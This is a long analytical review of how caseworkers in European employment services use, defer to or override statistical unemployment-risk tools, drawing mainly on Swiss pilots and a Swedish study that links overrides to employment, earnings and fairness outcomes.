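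An effect of that size could have lowered the caseworkers' measured accuracy. They predicted that 547 people would stay unemployed. If their extra help got 8 in 100 of these people into work who would otherwise have stayed unemployed, about 44 correct predictions would have been counted as wrong. Without the help, the caseworkers' accuracy would have been about 63.5 per cent, close to the model's. This is only an illustration, because the trial measured a different period and nobody knows what extra help the 547 people got. The problem affects the model less, because it was trained on the previous year's outcomes, which already included the effects of the help that people with similar records usually received.

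The data are now more than thirteen years old. Better methods would probably not improve the model's forecasts much. Gradient boosting had almost the same ROC-AUC as the random forest, and using monthly work histories going back 25 years, with over 1,800 inputs, hardly helped. Training on people who entered unemployment in the same winter as the survey sample raised ROC-AUC only from 0.702 to 0.712, and no agency could do that because it wouldn't yet know their outcomes. The human forecasts are more likely to have changed. Jobseekers' optimism may depend on the state of the labour market, and caseworkers' forecasts may depend on how much time they have for a first meeting.

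Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with all three sources. As of July 2026, catalogues listed the study by Berg and colleagues only as a working paper. The closest newer work, the French study *Biases-Informed Job Search Guidance* (2026), supports the German findings about jobseekers. A 10-point difference in the stated chance of finding work within six months was associated with a 4.1-point difference in the actual chance of finding it, compared with about 6 points in the German study. The French jobseekers were also too optimistic on average, whatever period the question covered.

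A French randomised experiment has since combined jobseekers' answers with the agency's records, as Berg and colleagues proposed, but for another purpose. The model in *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026) uses both to estimate the gap between each person's expected and real chance of finding work within three months. It would distinguish between two people with the same poor prospects if one knew this and the other was sure of finding a job soon. A forecast of long-term unemployment would put them in the same category, although the overconfident person may need to hear about the odds before any other help is useful.

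## How override works in practice and how often it is used

In the German study, caseworkers made their forecasts without seeing the model's. Services that use a model in their daily work usually show caseworkers its prediction, so they have to decide what caseworkers may do with it.

Some employment services leave caseworkers no choice. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) describes the American system, which included Kentucky's risk ranking. That system refers people to services automatically, in order of their predicted chance of using up their unemployment benefits.

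Estonia is at the other extreme. In 2019, Desiere and colleagues reported that its caseworkers had full discretion to classify jobseekers, and that the service invested in training them to do it well. Estonia has since adopted a statistical tool. According to *Algorithm Profiling in Public Employment Services (PES)* (2023), a policy brief from the EU-funded HECAT project, caseworkers still have full discretion when they use it. But the brief cites the 2019 review for this, and that review predates the tool and listed Estonia among the countries that relied on caseworkers' judgement.

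### What the caseworker sees and what an override costs

Most systems lie somewhere between these two.

| System | What the caseworker sees | What it takes to depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, 2014 to 2019 | One of three profiles | A change that the rules made difficult |
| Denmark, an earlier tool | A recommendation | A justification |
| Norway | A suggested category | Choosing another one before confirming |
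| Swiss programme pilot, 2005 | Expected months in work with each programme | Nothing |
| Swiss pilot in Fribourg, 2013 to 2014 | Expected length of unemployment | Nothing, because the tool recommends no action |

Caseworkers have the least information when they see only a category, because they can't tell how close the score is to the threshold. Seeing the score shows them this, and seeing the reasons behind it helps further. Suppose Anna's score is high mainly because of a long gap in her work history, and she explains that she spent it caring for her father. Her caseworker needs to know that the gap raised the score to tell whether her explanation is relevant and to ask whether the gap still matters.

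*Algorithmic Profiling in Public Employment Services* (Sirman-Winkler, Szafran and Wang, 2024), a draft review of nine qualitative studies from six European countries, reports that French advisers used to get a raw score without knowing which variables lay behind it. The French employment service later added reasons, hoping that advisers would use the score correctly and accept it more readily. According to the review, it also dropped the word "profiling", which had caused too much tension. Croatia's tool uses 18 variables and shows counsellors its result as a graphic and a written recommendation, according to Interreg Europe's *StAP (Statistically Assisted Profiling)*. But giving reasons may make caseworkers more willing to accept a score without improving their decisions. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, explanations made no significant difference on average.

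A caseworker who sees the recommendation before assessing the jobseeker may accept it without forming her own view, and the agency can't tell whether she agreed with it. In Fribourg, caseworkers had to enter their own forecast before they saw the model's. This takes a little time, but it gives the agency a record of what they thought.

The earlier Danish tool required caseworkers to give a reason for overriding it, and they disliked this so much that they collectively refused to use it. A written reason lets others check the decision later, but it also makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and overriding it means writing a paragraph and getting a supervisor's approval, some caseworkers will accept recommendations they think are wrong.

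Requiring a written reason also restricts what caseworkers can act on. In a 2021 Danish study included in Sirman-Winkler and colleagues' review, Petersen and colleagues found that municipal caseworkers relied on judgements of a person's character, intentions and reliability. The caseworkers thought these judgements could not and should not be reduced to bullet points. If they had to give written reasons, they would probably keep such impressions to themselves, which would sometimes waste real knowledge and sometimes protect the jobseeker from prejudice.

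### Poland's three profiles

In 2014, Poland introduced a points system that assigned each jobseeker to one of three profiles, based on their characteristics and their answers about motivation and readiness for work. Desiere and colleagues warn that rules this complex can be hard for caseworkers and jobseekers to understand.

The profile determined which kinds of help a person could apply for. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, 2 per cent of unemployed people were in profile I, 65 per cent in profile II and 33 per cent in profile III, which was for those furthest from the labour market. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska conclude in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the tool shut many people out of programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal. The help the law provided for people far from the labour market was mostly symbolic,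 according to *Profiling help for an unemployed person*. If Anna had been put in profile III by mistake, her counsellor could not simply have sent her on a course.

The counsellor would have had to change the profile first, and HIIG reports that the rules made this difficult. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, investigated the system using statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people. According to Sirman-Winkler and colleagues, researchers argued in 2015 that such systems can run almost automatically even though they are meant only to support staff. *Profiling help for an unemployed person* adds that profiling became a routine procedure over time.

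According to HIIG, jobseekers tried to get round the system in various ways. If nobody will change a profile after the tool produces it, the obvious alternative is for jobseekers to change the answers they give. An agency that counted only the profiles its counsellors had changed would miss these attempts.

Poland's data protection authority, its Ombudsman, civil society groups and trade unions all objected to the profiling system. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it in 2018, and Poland abolished it in June 2019. Labour office staff also criticised the system, mainly because they could not work effectively with the few kinds of help each profile allowed. A more accurate model would not have solved that problem, but making profiles easier to override or tying help less closely to them might have.

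### Scores that decide very little

In Flanders, jobseekers get a risk score 35 days after they register, and the service sorts them into four groups. They can enter job search counselling because the algorithm selects them, because a counsellor picks them or because they ask for it. *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling* (Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2024) compared people who entered by these three routes. The algorithm had selected only a small fraction of the sample, so counsellors mostly made their own choices alongside it and rarely had an algorithmic decision to override.

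Ernst and colleagues also found that the counsellors seemed to know valuable things about jobseekers' prospects that the risk score did not capture. Similarly, caseworkers' forecasts in the German study added a little to the model's. So Flanders would probably lose information if it used only the score to decide who gets counselling, unless it found a way to record what the counsellors know.

Portugal's tool also estimates each person's risk of long-term unemployment, and counsellors use the estimate when they assign help. When a score only informs the decision, the records may show what help a person got but not whether the counsellor considered the score. The only way to find out may be to study the counsellors themselves. Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2020) did this in *Algorithmic Long-Term Unemployment Risk Assessment in Use*, which examined how counsellors perceived and used the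 scores.

### A Swiss trial of programme recommendations

The clearest evidence on what caseworkers do with advice they are free to ignore comes from a trial that Behncke and colleagues ran in Swiss employment offices in 2005. Their tool estimated how many of the next twelve months each jobseeker would spend in a stable job, defined as one lasting at least three months, rather than flagging people at risk. It made separate estimates for starting a particular type of programme now and for starting none for the time being.

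In one example, the estimate was 6.7 months with no programme, 6.1 with a computer course and 2.7 with a job-search course. The tool showed the statistically best options in green and the worst in red, and updated the figures every two weeks. The researchers advised caseworkers to pick a green option, with a slight preference for the highest figure, but left the decision entirely to them.

Within each office, the researchers randomly divided the regular caseworkers into 146 who got access to the tool and 137 who didn't. They did not randomise individual jobseekers, because a caseworker who saw estimates for some of her clients might have applied what she learned to the rest. The tool also calculated recommendations for the control group's jobseekers, which their caseworkers never saw, so the researchers could measure how often caseworkers would have agreed with the tool by coincidence.

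They compared each recommendation with the first programme that the caseworker assigned within 90 days, counting no assignment as a choice of no programme. (The comparison leaves out Geneva, where caseworkers hardly ever opened the tool.)

| | Caseworkers with access | Caseworkers without access |
|---|---|---|
| Choice matched the top recommendation | 12% | 12% |
| Choice matched any of the best options | 29% | 29% |

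Access to the tool made no difference. Longer follow-up periods gave similar results.

One reason is that caseworkers opened the estimates for only 37 per cent of their jobseekers, and 21 caseworkers never opened any. The averages could therefore hide a modest effect on the jobseekers whose estimates were opened. If viewing an estimate had raised agreement by 10 percentage points, the overall figure would have risen by less than 4. Behncke and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that unopened estimates had no effect. Among people who had registered before the trial began, viewing still had no effect on agreement. Among newcomers the estimated effect was slightly negative, but this could easily be due to chance.

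The control group's choices clearly differed from the recommendations, so caseworkers were not already making the recommended choices. Behncke and colleagues suggest that the caseworkers trusted their own experience more, or feared that a national version of the tool would take away their freedom to decide. The researchers had excluded caseworkers who said in advance that they did not want to take part, so a few open opponents cannot explain the result.

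The caseworkers may also have had goals other than maximising employment over the next year. In a survey of Swiss caseworkers, about 40 per cent said their main goal with low-qualified jobseekers was to improve the person's situation, 35 per cent said lasting reintegration and 25 per cent said a quick return to work. An estimate of months in work over the next year is of limited use to a caseworker who mainly wants to help a client recover from a crisis.

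It is hard to say whether caseworkers were wrong to ignore the tool. Because they did, the trial couldn't test whether following its recommendations would have got more people into work. Earlier Swiss research had found that caseworkers chose programmes no better than a random draw would have, so their choices could have been improved. But the tool was built on data about people who registered between 2001 and 2003, and some courses had changed since then.

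Behncke and colleagues conclude that a tool is unlikely to work if caseworkers have full discretion, at least during a pilot, and they suggest paying bonuses for compliance. Bonuses would make it possible to measure how useful the recommendations are when caseworkers follow them. But they would also reward caseworkers for ignoring what they know about a jobseeker, and that knowledge is the main reason for giving them discretion. This might be acceptable in a temporary experiment, but making the bonuses permanent would leave the override nearly meaningless.

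### A forecast that moved effort the wrong way

Caseworkers in Fribourg responded to the prediction tool, but not as the canton had intended. The model predicted how long each jobseeker would take to find work, so that caseworkers could give more support to those expected to take a long time. Arni and Körtner (2026) analysed 3,183 cases from October 2013 to February 2014 in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*. Each of the 86 caseworkers saw the forecast for a randomly chosen half of their jobseekers.

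On average, the caseworkers expected unemployment to last about 140 days, while the model predicted about 156. Seeing the model's forecast changed the caseworkers' expectations. Jobseekers with short forecasts got more attention, as caseworkers became more likely to arrange a second meeting with them within a month. These jobseekers also became willing to accept lower wages and left unemployment sooner, but their eventual wages were no different.

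Arni and Körtner think the caseworkers were acting out of fear of blame. Without a forecast, a supervisor can't easily tell whether a long spell of unemployment is due to poor work by the caseworker or to a difficult case. If the model predicts 80 days for Anna and she is still unemployed after 120, her caseworker is easier to blame. Arni and Körtner doubt that caseworkers were favouring easy cases to improve their results, which is known as cream-skimming, because when caseworkers saw no forecast, they did not put more effort into people they themselves expected to find work quickly.

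This is plausible in Switzerland, where supervisors monitor figures on rapid reintegration and long-term unemployment. In a survey from 2013, 23 per cent of caseworkers had written targets linked to these figures, and another 57 per cent had no formal targets but discussed their performance with supervisors. The effect in Fribourg was also strongest when the caseworker had expected a short spell of unemployment. This fits the theory, because caseworkers have most reason to try hard when the forecast is achievable.

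Another possible explanation for that last finding is that two favourable forecasts persuaded caseworkers that one more meeting would get the person into work. The experiment varied whether caseworkers saw the forecast, not what their supervisors could see, so it did not directly test whether fear of blame affected their decisions.

### Deferring to the tool and ignoring it

A caseworker can make a mistake by accepting a recommendation despite knowing something that should change it, or by ignoring the tool and missing useful information from the records. Both may happen in the same office. In the French study that Sirman-Winkler and colleagues reviewed, some advisers ignored the tools and filled in the data afterwards, some used them to check their own diagnosis, and others left most of the diagnosis to the tools.

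Time pressure can lead caseworkers either to accept a recommendation or to skip it. Accepting it is quickest when it is already on the screen, but skipping it is quicker when the caseworker has to log in to a website to find it, as in the Swiss programme pilot. Lack of time also makes it harder to find grounds for disagreeing. In Rotterdam, high caseloads meant that work coaches could not always search the files for information about a jobseeker, and caseworkers in a Danish jobcentre spent half their time collecting and assembling information from different systems.

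Accountability for results affects officials differently depending on whether a tool recommends an action or only gives a forecast. Arni and Körtner cite research on bail, which found that judges followed an algorithm's recommendation partly because it protected them from blame if the defendant reoffended. If Arni and Körtner's account of Fribourg is right, a forecast alone exposes caseworkers to more scrutiny, because supervisors can judge their results against it. An agency that wants caseworkers to think for themselves should therefore worry more about deference when its tool recommends actions.

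Distrust can stop a tool from ever being used. Canada spent much of the 1990s developing a system that would have left all decisions to frontline staff, but many of them saw it as a threat to their jobs, partly because the ministry was about to reorganise. One caseworker objected, "I deal with people, not statistics". Staff resistance and concerns about data security stopped the project, and in 2002 the government deleted the database. People also tend to lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake, so one absurd score may lead a caseworker to discount many sensible ones.

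More experienced staff seem more likely to ignore a tool. In France, older advisers with civil service status insisted that they needed no statistics to assess an unemployed person, while younger advisers were more willing to use the tool. New recruits got nine days of training, mostly on the computer systems, which probably did little to prepare them to question a score. But the two groups differed in age, job security and training as well as experience, so it isn't clear which of these explains their attitudes to the tool.

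A lack of skill can also make it hard for caseworkers to judge when the tool is wrong. Some of the Rotterdam coaches did not know exactly what the terms on their data dashboard meant and so entered information incorrectly. One coach rated their own ability to use the dashboard at 6 out of 10.

Sirman-Winkler and colleagues conclude from the nine studies that profiling tends to increase caseworkers' administrative work. The evidence is rather weak, because several of the studies are mainly about other technology. For example, Danish caseworkers complained that they could not read several notes at once, but this was a problem with a case-handling system and could occur without profiling. The review is more convincing on how differently caseworkers treat the same tool.

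### What an override rate can show

An agency can easily count how often its caseworkers depart from the recommendation, but the count is not a reliable measure of human control or of the model's quality. In the Swiss programme pilot, caseworkers with access to the tool chose something other than the top recommendation for 88 per cent of jobseekers. This is not evidence of mass rejection, because for most of these jobseekers the caseworker had never opened the recommendation, and caseworkers without access departed from it just as often. The other 12 per cent got the recommended option, but that doesn't show that their caseworkers followed the tool.

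A low override rate can be just as misleading. Suppose caseworkers in each of two offices override 5 per cent of the tool's recommendations. In the first office, they would have made the same decision without the tool for 95 per cent of jobseekers, so it has changed almost nothing. In the second, they would have made the same decision for only 75 per cent, so the tool has changed about 20 decisions in every 100. Those changes could be improvements, or caseworkers could have given in too easily when the tool was wrong.

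An agency needs to know what caseworkers would have decided on their own to tell the two offices apart. It can ask them before they see the recommendation, as Fribourg did, or withhold the tool from some caseworkers for a while, as in the programme pilot. It can then look for signs of why an override rate is low.

| Possible reason for a low override rate | What the agency would expect to see |
|---|---|
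| The model is good and caseworkers check it | Caseworkers' independent judgements mostly match the recommendations, and they notice errors planted in training cases |
| Caseworkers defer to the tool | Their independent judgements often differ, but their final decisions rarely do |
| Overriding is too much trouble, or caseworkers fear blame | Overrides become more common when the agency stops asking for reasons or approval |
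| People adjust the answers instead | Caseworkers or jobseekers revise their entries, and many scores end up just past the threshold |

Several of these reasons can apply at once. In Poland, the rules made profiles difficult to change, the procedure had become routine and jobseekers were trying to influence their profiles, so a small number of changes would have been very weak evidence of how accurate the points system was.

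If two caseworkers in the same office see similar jobseekers, but one overrides 1 per cent of recommendations and the other 20 per cent, the model's errors can't explain the gap. At least one of them is overriding too little or too much. An office-wide average would hide this. A target for that average could make it worse, because the caseworker who knows most might be told to override less.

Caseworkers may also override often for several reasons, such as having new information, distrusting the tool, or having a different goal from the one it was built for. Asking them for a short reason in a random sample of cases, including some in which they accepted the recommendation, would help distinguish these causes without adding work to every override. It wouldn't show whether the overrides were right.

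## Whether overriding the model improves decisions in Sweden

When caseworkers at Sweden's public employment service overrode recommendations in 2022, they seem to have made decisions slightly worse on average. In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) studied 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers, who overrode 13.5 per cent of the recommendations. To judge whether they were right to do so, she estimated what would have happened if they had followed the recommendations. She describes the result as the first evidence of its kind from an employment service.

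The figures here come from the October 2025 draft, which became the first paper in Rambjer's doctoral thesis. Uppsala University's *Lovisa Rambjer defended her doctoral thesis on 1 June* (2026) gives the same conclusions, that overrides made targeting less accurate and lowered employment, but no figures. *Prediction versus discretion*, by Fredriksson and Rambjer, describes a project on the same questions at IFAU, a Swedish institute that evaluates labour market policy, but gives no results.

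### The tool and the rules for overriding it

The Swedish service introduced its tool in 2020 to predict whether a jobseeker will find work without help within six months. The tool uses 26 inputs, some of which jobseekers supply when they register, including their age, country of birth, disability, education, target occupation and the hours they want to work. The agency adds its own records of earlier registrations and programmes, and statistics about the jobseeker's postcode, such as local unemployment and median income.

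The developers could use only data from a single database, and nobody could verify the self-reported facts. The inputs included no past earnings or employment records, although these improved the forecasts most in Mueller and Spinnewijn's Swedish study. As a result, the tool relied heavily on postcodes and distinguished poorly between neighbours.

The outcome records were also faulty. When the agency checked case files by hand, 20 to 25 per cent mentioned a job or full-time studies missing from the register. The model therefore learned from many successes recorded as failures.

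According to the agency, the tool classified 68 per cent of people correctly, compared with 57 per cent for "random classification". Whether this is a good result depends on what the agency meant by random. If 57 per cent is the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome, the tool was clearly better. But if it is the accuracy of guessing in the same proportions as the real outcomes, the more common outcome must have made up about 69 per cent of cases, and always predicting it would have been as accurate as the tool.

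The score adds the predicted chance of full-time work to that of part-time work, so it isn't a probability. The tool recommended searching alone to people who scored above a threshold, which was 0.2 for most people, and intensive support, such as training or a language course, to those who scored below it. After 250 days of unemployment (180 from September 2022), the threshold rose with time, and the tool could also recommend job search assistance from a private company. A person's recommendation could therefore change as she stayed unemployed, even if her score didn't.

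Caseworkers saw only the recommended category, not the score. They usually met the jobseeker remotely within two weeks of registration. The agency has eleven standard questions for this assessment, including whether the person expects to find a job or start studying within three months. This gave caseworkers a self-assessment that isn't among the tool's inputs.

Caseworkers needed a committee's approval to give someone job search assistance that the tool had not recommended, and had to record a reason if they rejected a recommendation to give it. They could make other overrides freely. They could also correct the inputs and run the tool again, and this changed the recommendation at about 5 per cent of first meetings with people the tool had already scored at registration.

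In April 2023 the agency replaced this tool because it performed poorly. It trained the new tool on everyone on the register instead of only newcomers, and added time unemployed as an input. Caseworkers can now see which factors mattered most and can override any recommendation without approval. The agency puts the new tool's accuracy at 74.9 per cent. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* examines the wording of the reasons jobseekers are given for decisions.

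### Highest risk or largest gain

The Swedish government wants the agency to prioritise people at high risk of long-term unemployment, and it also wants more people in work. These aims conflict if those at highest risk are not the people programmes help most.

Rambjer expresses the choice as a weighted sum. If y₀ is a person's chance of finding work alone and y₁ the chance with a programme, the value of sending that person to a programme is

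α × (1 − y₀) + (1 − α) × (y₁ − y₀)

The first part is the person's risk of not finding work without help, and the second is the gain from the programme. The weight α, between 0 and 1, shows how much the policymaker cares about risk compared with gain. The agency should send the people with the highest values to the programme until it runs out of places.

Anna and Johan are invented jobseekers competing for one place on a course. Anna has a 30 per cent chance of finding work without the course and a 35 per cent chance with it. Johan's chances are 50 and 65 per cent. If α is 0.5, Anna's value is 0.375 and Johan's is 0.325, so she gets the place. If α is 0.2, the values are 0.18 and 0.22, so he gets it. Anna gets the place whenever α is above one third.

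The Swedish tool predicts only y₀. Even a perfect forecast of y₀ would give the best ranking for every possible number of places only if people with worse chances of finding work always gained at least as much from a programme as people with better chances. This condition is plausible in bail decisions, because detention prevents more misconduct the more likely a defendant is to commit it. In employment services, earlier studies generally find larger gains among people at higher risk, but there can be many exceptions to this average pattern, like Johan.

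A caseworker who sends Johan on the course instead of Anna may therefore look like a poor forecaster but still raise employment. So Rambjer tested separately whether overrides moved programmes away from the people at highest risk and whether overrides changed how many people found work.

### Estimating outcomes that nobody saw

If the tool recommends that a jobseeker search alone but the caseworker sends him on a course, nobody can observe whether he would have found work alone, which is known as the selective labels problem. Studying only the jobseekers whom caseworkers left to search alone doesn't solve it, because caseworkers may have had good reasons for choosing them. Including people on programmes doesn't solve it either, because the programmes may have affected their outcomes.

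Jobseekers choose a time for the meeting, and the agency then allocates the slots to caseworkers unsystematically. Rambjer checked that the allocation was close to random. Characteristics such as age, education and country of birth strongly predicted the score, but together they did not predict whether a person met a caseworker who often overrode the tool. Large differences between caseworkers' results are therefore unlikely to come from differences between the jobseekers they met.

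Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed a method that uses such differences to study American bail decisions. There, the missing outcome is how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. Applied to the Swedish tool, the method works as follows:

1. Choose a threshold and keep only the jobseekers with scores at or above it. These are the people the tool would leave to search alone.
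2. For each caseworker, calculate what share of these people she left to search alone, and what share of those found work.
3. Plot the two shares for all caseworkers, fit a line and extend it to the point where a caseworker would leave everyone in the group to search alone.
4. Take the employment rate at that point as the tool's result for this threshold.
5. Repeat this for many thresholds, and compare each caseworker with the tool at the threshold where it would leave the same share of all jobseekers to search alone.

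Suppose a threshold keeps 90 per cent of all jobseekers. In this group, caseworkers who left 80 per cent of people to search alone saw 61 per cent of those find work, and caseworkers who left 90 per cent saw 59 per cent. A straight line through these invented figures reaches 57 per cent when everyone searches alone. Because jobseekers meet caseworkers more or less at random, a caseworker who left the whole group to search alone should see the group's average employment rate, so 57 per cent is the estimate for the tool.

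If a caseworker leaves 90 per cent of her jobseekers to search alone and 56 per cent of that group find work, she has done one percentage point worse than the tool. A higher rate is better on this measure because the people who get no programme should be those who can find work without one.

The method requires no assumptions about how well programmes work or what caseworkers know. But no caseworker left everyone to search alone. The share of jobseekers each caseworker left to do so ranged from 71 to 97 per cent, so the result depends partly on whether the line stays straight above 97 per cent.

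Rambjer also tried a more cautious approach, assuming first that all the unseen outcomes were failures and then that all were successes. The resulting range for the tool was wide enough to include the caseworkers' average. She writes that this rules out an improvement from overrides, but that doesn't seem to follow if the tool's true result could be above or below the caseworkers'.

### How the caseworkers sorted people by risk

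If caseworkers had always followed the tool, 91 per cent of jobseekers would have searched alone, and 56.6 per cent of those would have found full-time work within six months. The caseworkers left 87.4 per cent to search alone, and 56.5 per cent of those found such work. The caseworkers gave programmes to more people, so if they had chosen those at highest risk, the jobseekers left to search alone should have done better than under the tool. With equal shares searching alone, the employment rate in that group was 1.3 percentage points lower under the caseworkers' choices than it would have been under the tool's ranking.

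Only 20 per cent of the caseworkers beat the tool. The true share may be slightly higher, because Rambjer moved each caseworker's result towards the average to correct for luck in small samples, which also makes caseworkers look more alike than they probably are. In the bail study, Angelova and colleagues found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

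Comparing each way of sorting jobseekers with a random choice of the same number of people shows how little even the tool achieved.

| Who decides who searches alone | Employment rate compared with random choice |
|---|---|
| The original score | 2.8 points higher |
| The score with thresholds that rise over time | 1.8 points higher |
| The caseworkers | 0.5 points higher |

The agency's own thresholds therefore caused a loss of 1.0 point, almost as much as the caseworkers' overrides did. The thresholds moved programmes towards people who had already been unemployed for a long time and away from newly unemployed people at high risk. The agency may have wanted this, since the government had told it to help both groups.

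Rambjer writes that the caseworkers did 0.5 points worse than random choice, which contradicts the last row of her table. The table is probably right, because 1.8 minus 1.3 is 0.5, and 71 per cent of the caseworkers did better than random. She also reports standard errors of 0.000 for these gaps, which looks too precise for figures that depend on extending a line.

The recommendation seems to have had little influence on decisions about jobseekers near the threshold. Just below it, caseworkers overrode about 70 per cent of the recommendations for a programme. The share of people they left to search alone rose smoothly with the score, with no jump where the recommendation changed. So for these jobseekers, the study compares the tool with what caseworkers would probably have decided anyway, much as in the Swiss pilot of programme recommendations.

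### Employment and earnings

To find out whether overrides affected employment, Rambjer compared jobseekers who had met caseworkers with high override rates to those who had met caseworkers with low ones, whether or not the jobseekers went on a programme. For each jobseeker, she calculated the caseworker's override rate from the other people that caseworker had met, so that the jobseeker's own case could not affect it.

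A caseworker who overrode the tool at the average rate lowered the share of jobseekers in full-time work within six months by about 1.4 percentage points, compared with one who never overrode it. That is about 14 fewer people per 1,000, with a margin of error from about 4 to 25.

At twelve months, the estimated loss was about 0.7 points, which could easily be due to chance. Fewer than half of the jobseekers had been followed for that long, and the margin of error runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of 0.7. The result doesn't show that the early loss disappeared.

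Earnings fell by about 3 per cent over both the first six months and the first twelve months. At the average override rate, this is roughly 2,400 kronor (250 dollars) over six months and 5,300 kronor (560 dollars) over twelve. The twelve-month figure is statistically significant only when the comparison accounts for the mix of recommendations that each caseworker's jobseekers received.

Sending more people to programmes can be expected to cause some short-term loss, because people on a course have less time to look for work, an effect economists call lock-in. In a slightly larger set of 131,363 decisions, caseworkers mainly used overrides to send more people to programmes.

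| Tool's recommendation | Left to search alone | Job search assistance | Intensive support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 107,865 | 0 | 10,953 |
| Job search assistance | 2,798 | 2,262 | 2,008 |
| Intensive support | 4,034 | 0 | 1,443 |

(The 13.5 per cent counts only changes between searching alone and a programme, not changes from one kind of programme to the other.)

Caseworkers moved 10,953 people into programmes and 6,832 out of them. They rejected almost three quarters of the recommendations for intensive support but only 9 per cent of the recommendations that people search for work on their own.

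Rambjer calculates that most of the lost employment came from caseworkers' choice of whom to send to programmes rather than from the number they sent. She estimates that sending someone to a programme against the recommendation lowered their chance of full-time work within six months by 16 percentage points, while leaving someone to search alone against the recommendation raised it by 12. Both estimates are so imprecise that they could be due to chance. If they are roughly right, limiting overrides in both directions would prevent some that help people find work sooner.

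The caseworkers who did better than the tool also sent fewer of their jobseekers to a programme against its recommendation, 5 per cent compared with 9 per cent for the other caseworkers. They were slightly more likely to override it by leaving people to search alone. They earned about the same as the others and did not have more experience by a statistically significant margin on any measure.

After six months, 43 per cent of the people who met these caseworkers were in full-time work, compared with 37.5 per cent. But the comparison is partly circular, because Rambjer identified the better caseworkers by how many of the jobseekers they left to search alone found work, and those jobseekers are most of the people they met. A caseworker who happened to meet luckier people would do well on both measures.

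Caseworkers who override often might also differ in other ways, such as choosing worse courses. Rambjer describes the correlation between override rates and results among people on programmes as slightly positive, but her chart shows a slightly negative one. The negative correlation is small and could be due to chance, but if it is real, part of the lost employment is due to the choice of course rather than the overrides.

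### The reasons caseworkers gave

Caseworkers had to record a reason when they turned down a recommendation of job search assistance. Most typed it in their own words, and Rambjer classified the answers by hand. When a caseworker turned down a recommendation and left the jobseeker to search alone, she could observe what happened without a programme. The rates below are calculated from her random benchmark of 55.6 per cent.

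| Reason for leaving the person to search alone | People | In full-time work within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Already working to some extent, or has a job lined up | 1,164 | 79% |
| High chance of finding work | 502 | 62% |
| Gets help from an organisation run by employers and unions | 295 | 39% |
| On the board of a company | 448 | 38% |
| Declines the programme | 195 | 24% |

The most common reason for overriding the model is information that can't be recorded in a register, such as Anna's old employer planning to rehire in March. Caseworkers were usually right to act on this information. The 79 per cent figure may understate how often they were right, because someone who took a part-time job would not count as having found full-time work.

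People who declined a programme did very badly. Under the rules, caseworkers had to consider a jobseeker's objections but could insist on the programme, and a person who still refused could lose benefits. Some of these people may have had good grounds for refusing, and their poor outcomes don't show that a programme would have helped them. The outcomes do suggest that a refusal is weak evidence that someone can manage alone.

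Two of the reasons were based on the agency's eligibility rules rather than on forecasts. People on a company's board and people who already got help from an employer and union organisation were not eligible for a programme. The tool didn't apply these rules, so the comparison counts caseworkers as departing from it when they were following the agency's instructions. This explains little of the caseworkers' overall result, because the 743 people in these two groups lowered the employment rate among everyone left to search alone by only about 0.1 percentage points.

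The reasons also cover only a minority of overrides, because caseworkers did not have to explain sending someone to intensive support when the tool would have left that person to search alone. These decisions made up 62 per cent of all overrides. They may reflect health problems that came up in conversation, a wish to help someone who asked, or a mistaken belief that the person would gain a lot from a course, but the records don't show which.

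Rambjer concludes from the "high chance" cases that poor forecasting alone can't explain why caseworkers did worse than the tool. If it did, she argues, their forecasts should have been worse than random, but 62 per cent is better than the benchmark. She thinks caseworkers were instead trying to send the people who would gain most, but misjudged who those people were.

Caseworkers may well have had other goals, but these cases can't establish that. A caseworker can forecast better than random and still worse than the tool, as the caseworkers did overall. The 62 per cent figure is also uncertain. In another table, Rambjer splits the caseworkers who gave this reason into those who beat the tool and those who did not, and the employment rates are 56 and 35 per cent, which cannot average to 62. That table covers only 69 cases and the first covers 502, a difference the draft doesn't explain.

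### Immigrants and natives

The tool recommended programmes for immigrants more than twice as often as for natives. Caseworkers almost removed the gap, mainly by sending more natives to programmes.

| Group | Share for whom the tool recommended a programme | Share whom caseworkers sent to one |
|---|---|---|
| Natives | 6.6% | 12.7% |
| Immigrants | 16.1% | 15.3% |
| Men | 8.4% | 14.3% |
| Women | 9.7% | 12.3% |
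| Older jobseekers | 9.4% | 14.0% |
| Younger jobseekers | 8.7% | 12.7% |

Immigrants also had worse prospects on average, so some gap is reasonable. Rambjer adjusts for this by treating an allocation as fair if the share of each group placed on programmes is inversely proportional to that group's average chance of finding work without help. After the adjustment, about 7 percentage points of the original 9.5-point gap remained, and she concludes that the tool was biased in favour of immigrants.

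Even a perfect forecast could fail this test. Suppose everyone has either a 20 or a 60 per cent chance of finding work without help. The lower chance applies to 5 per cent of one group and 15 per cent of another, so the groups' average chances are 58 and 54 per cent. A tool that selected all the people with the lower chance, and only them, would select three times the share of the second group, although the averages hardly differ. A better test would be whether immigrants and natives with the same score were equally likely to find work without help.

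The tool may still have overestimated immigrants' risk. It used country of birth, and the agency trained it on new jobseekers in general. But the study includes only people handled by central offices, and anyone who needed a translator went to a local office. The immigrants in the study therefore probably had better prospects than other immigrants in the training data, which may explain some of the apparent bias.

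Whether the tool favoured immigrants also depends on whether being placed in a programme helps the jobseeker. Programmes offer support, but they may delay finding work, and jobseekers who refuse a place can lose benefits. Someone who thinks the programmes mostly waste time would call the same gap a bias against immigrants.

For natives, a caseworker with the average override rate lowered full-time employment within six months by about 1.6 percentage points. For immigrants, the estimate was 0.9 points and could be due to chance. Rambjer takes this to mean that overrides did not affect immigrants, but the study included only a third as many immigrants as natives, so their estimate is much less precise. The difference between the two groups could also easily be due to chance. The evidence that caseworkers made access to programmes more equal is therefore much stronger than the evidence that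 only natives were less likely to find full-time work as a result.

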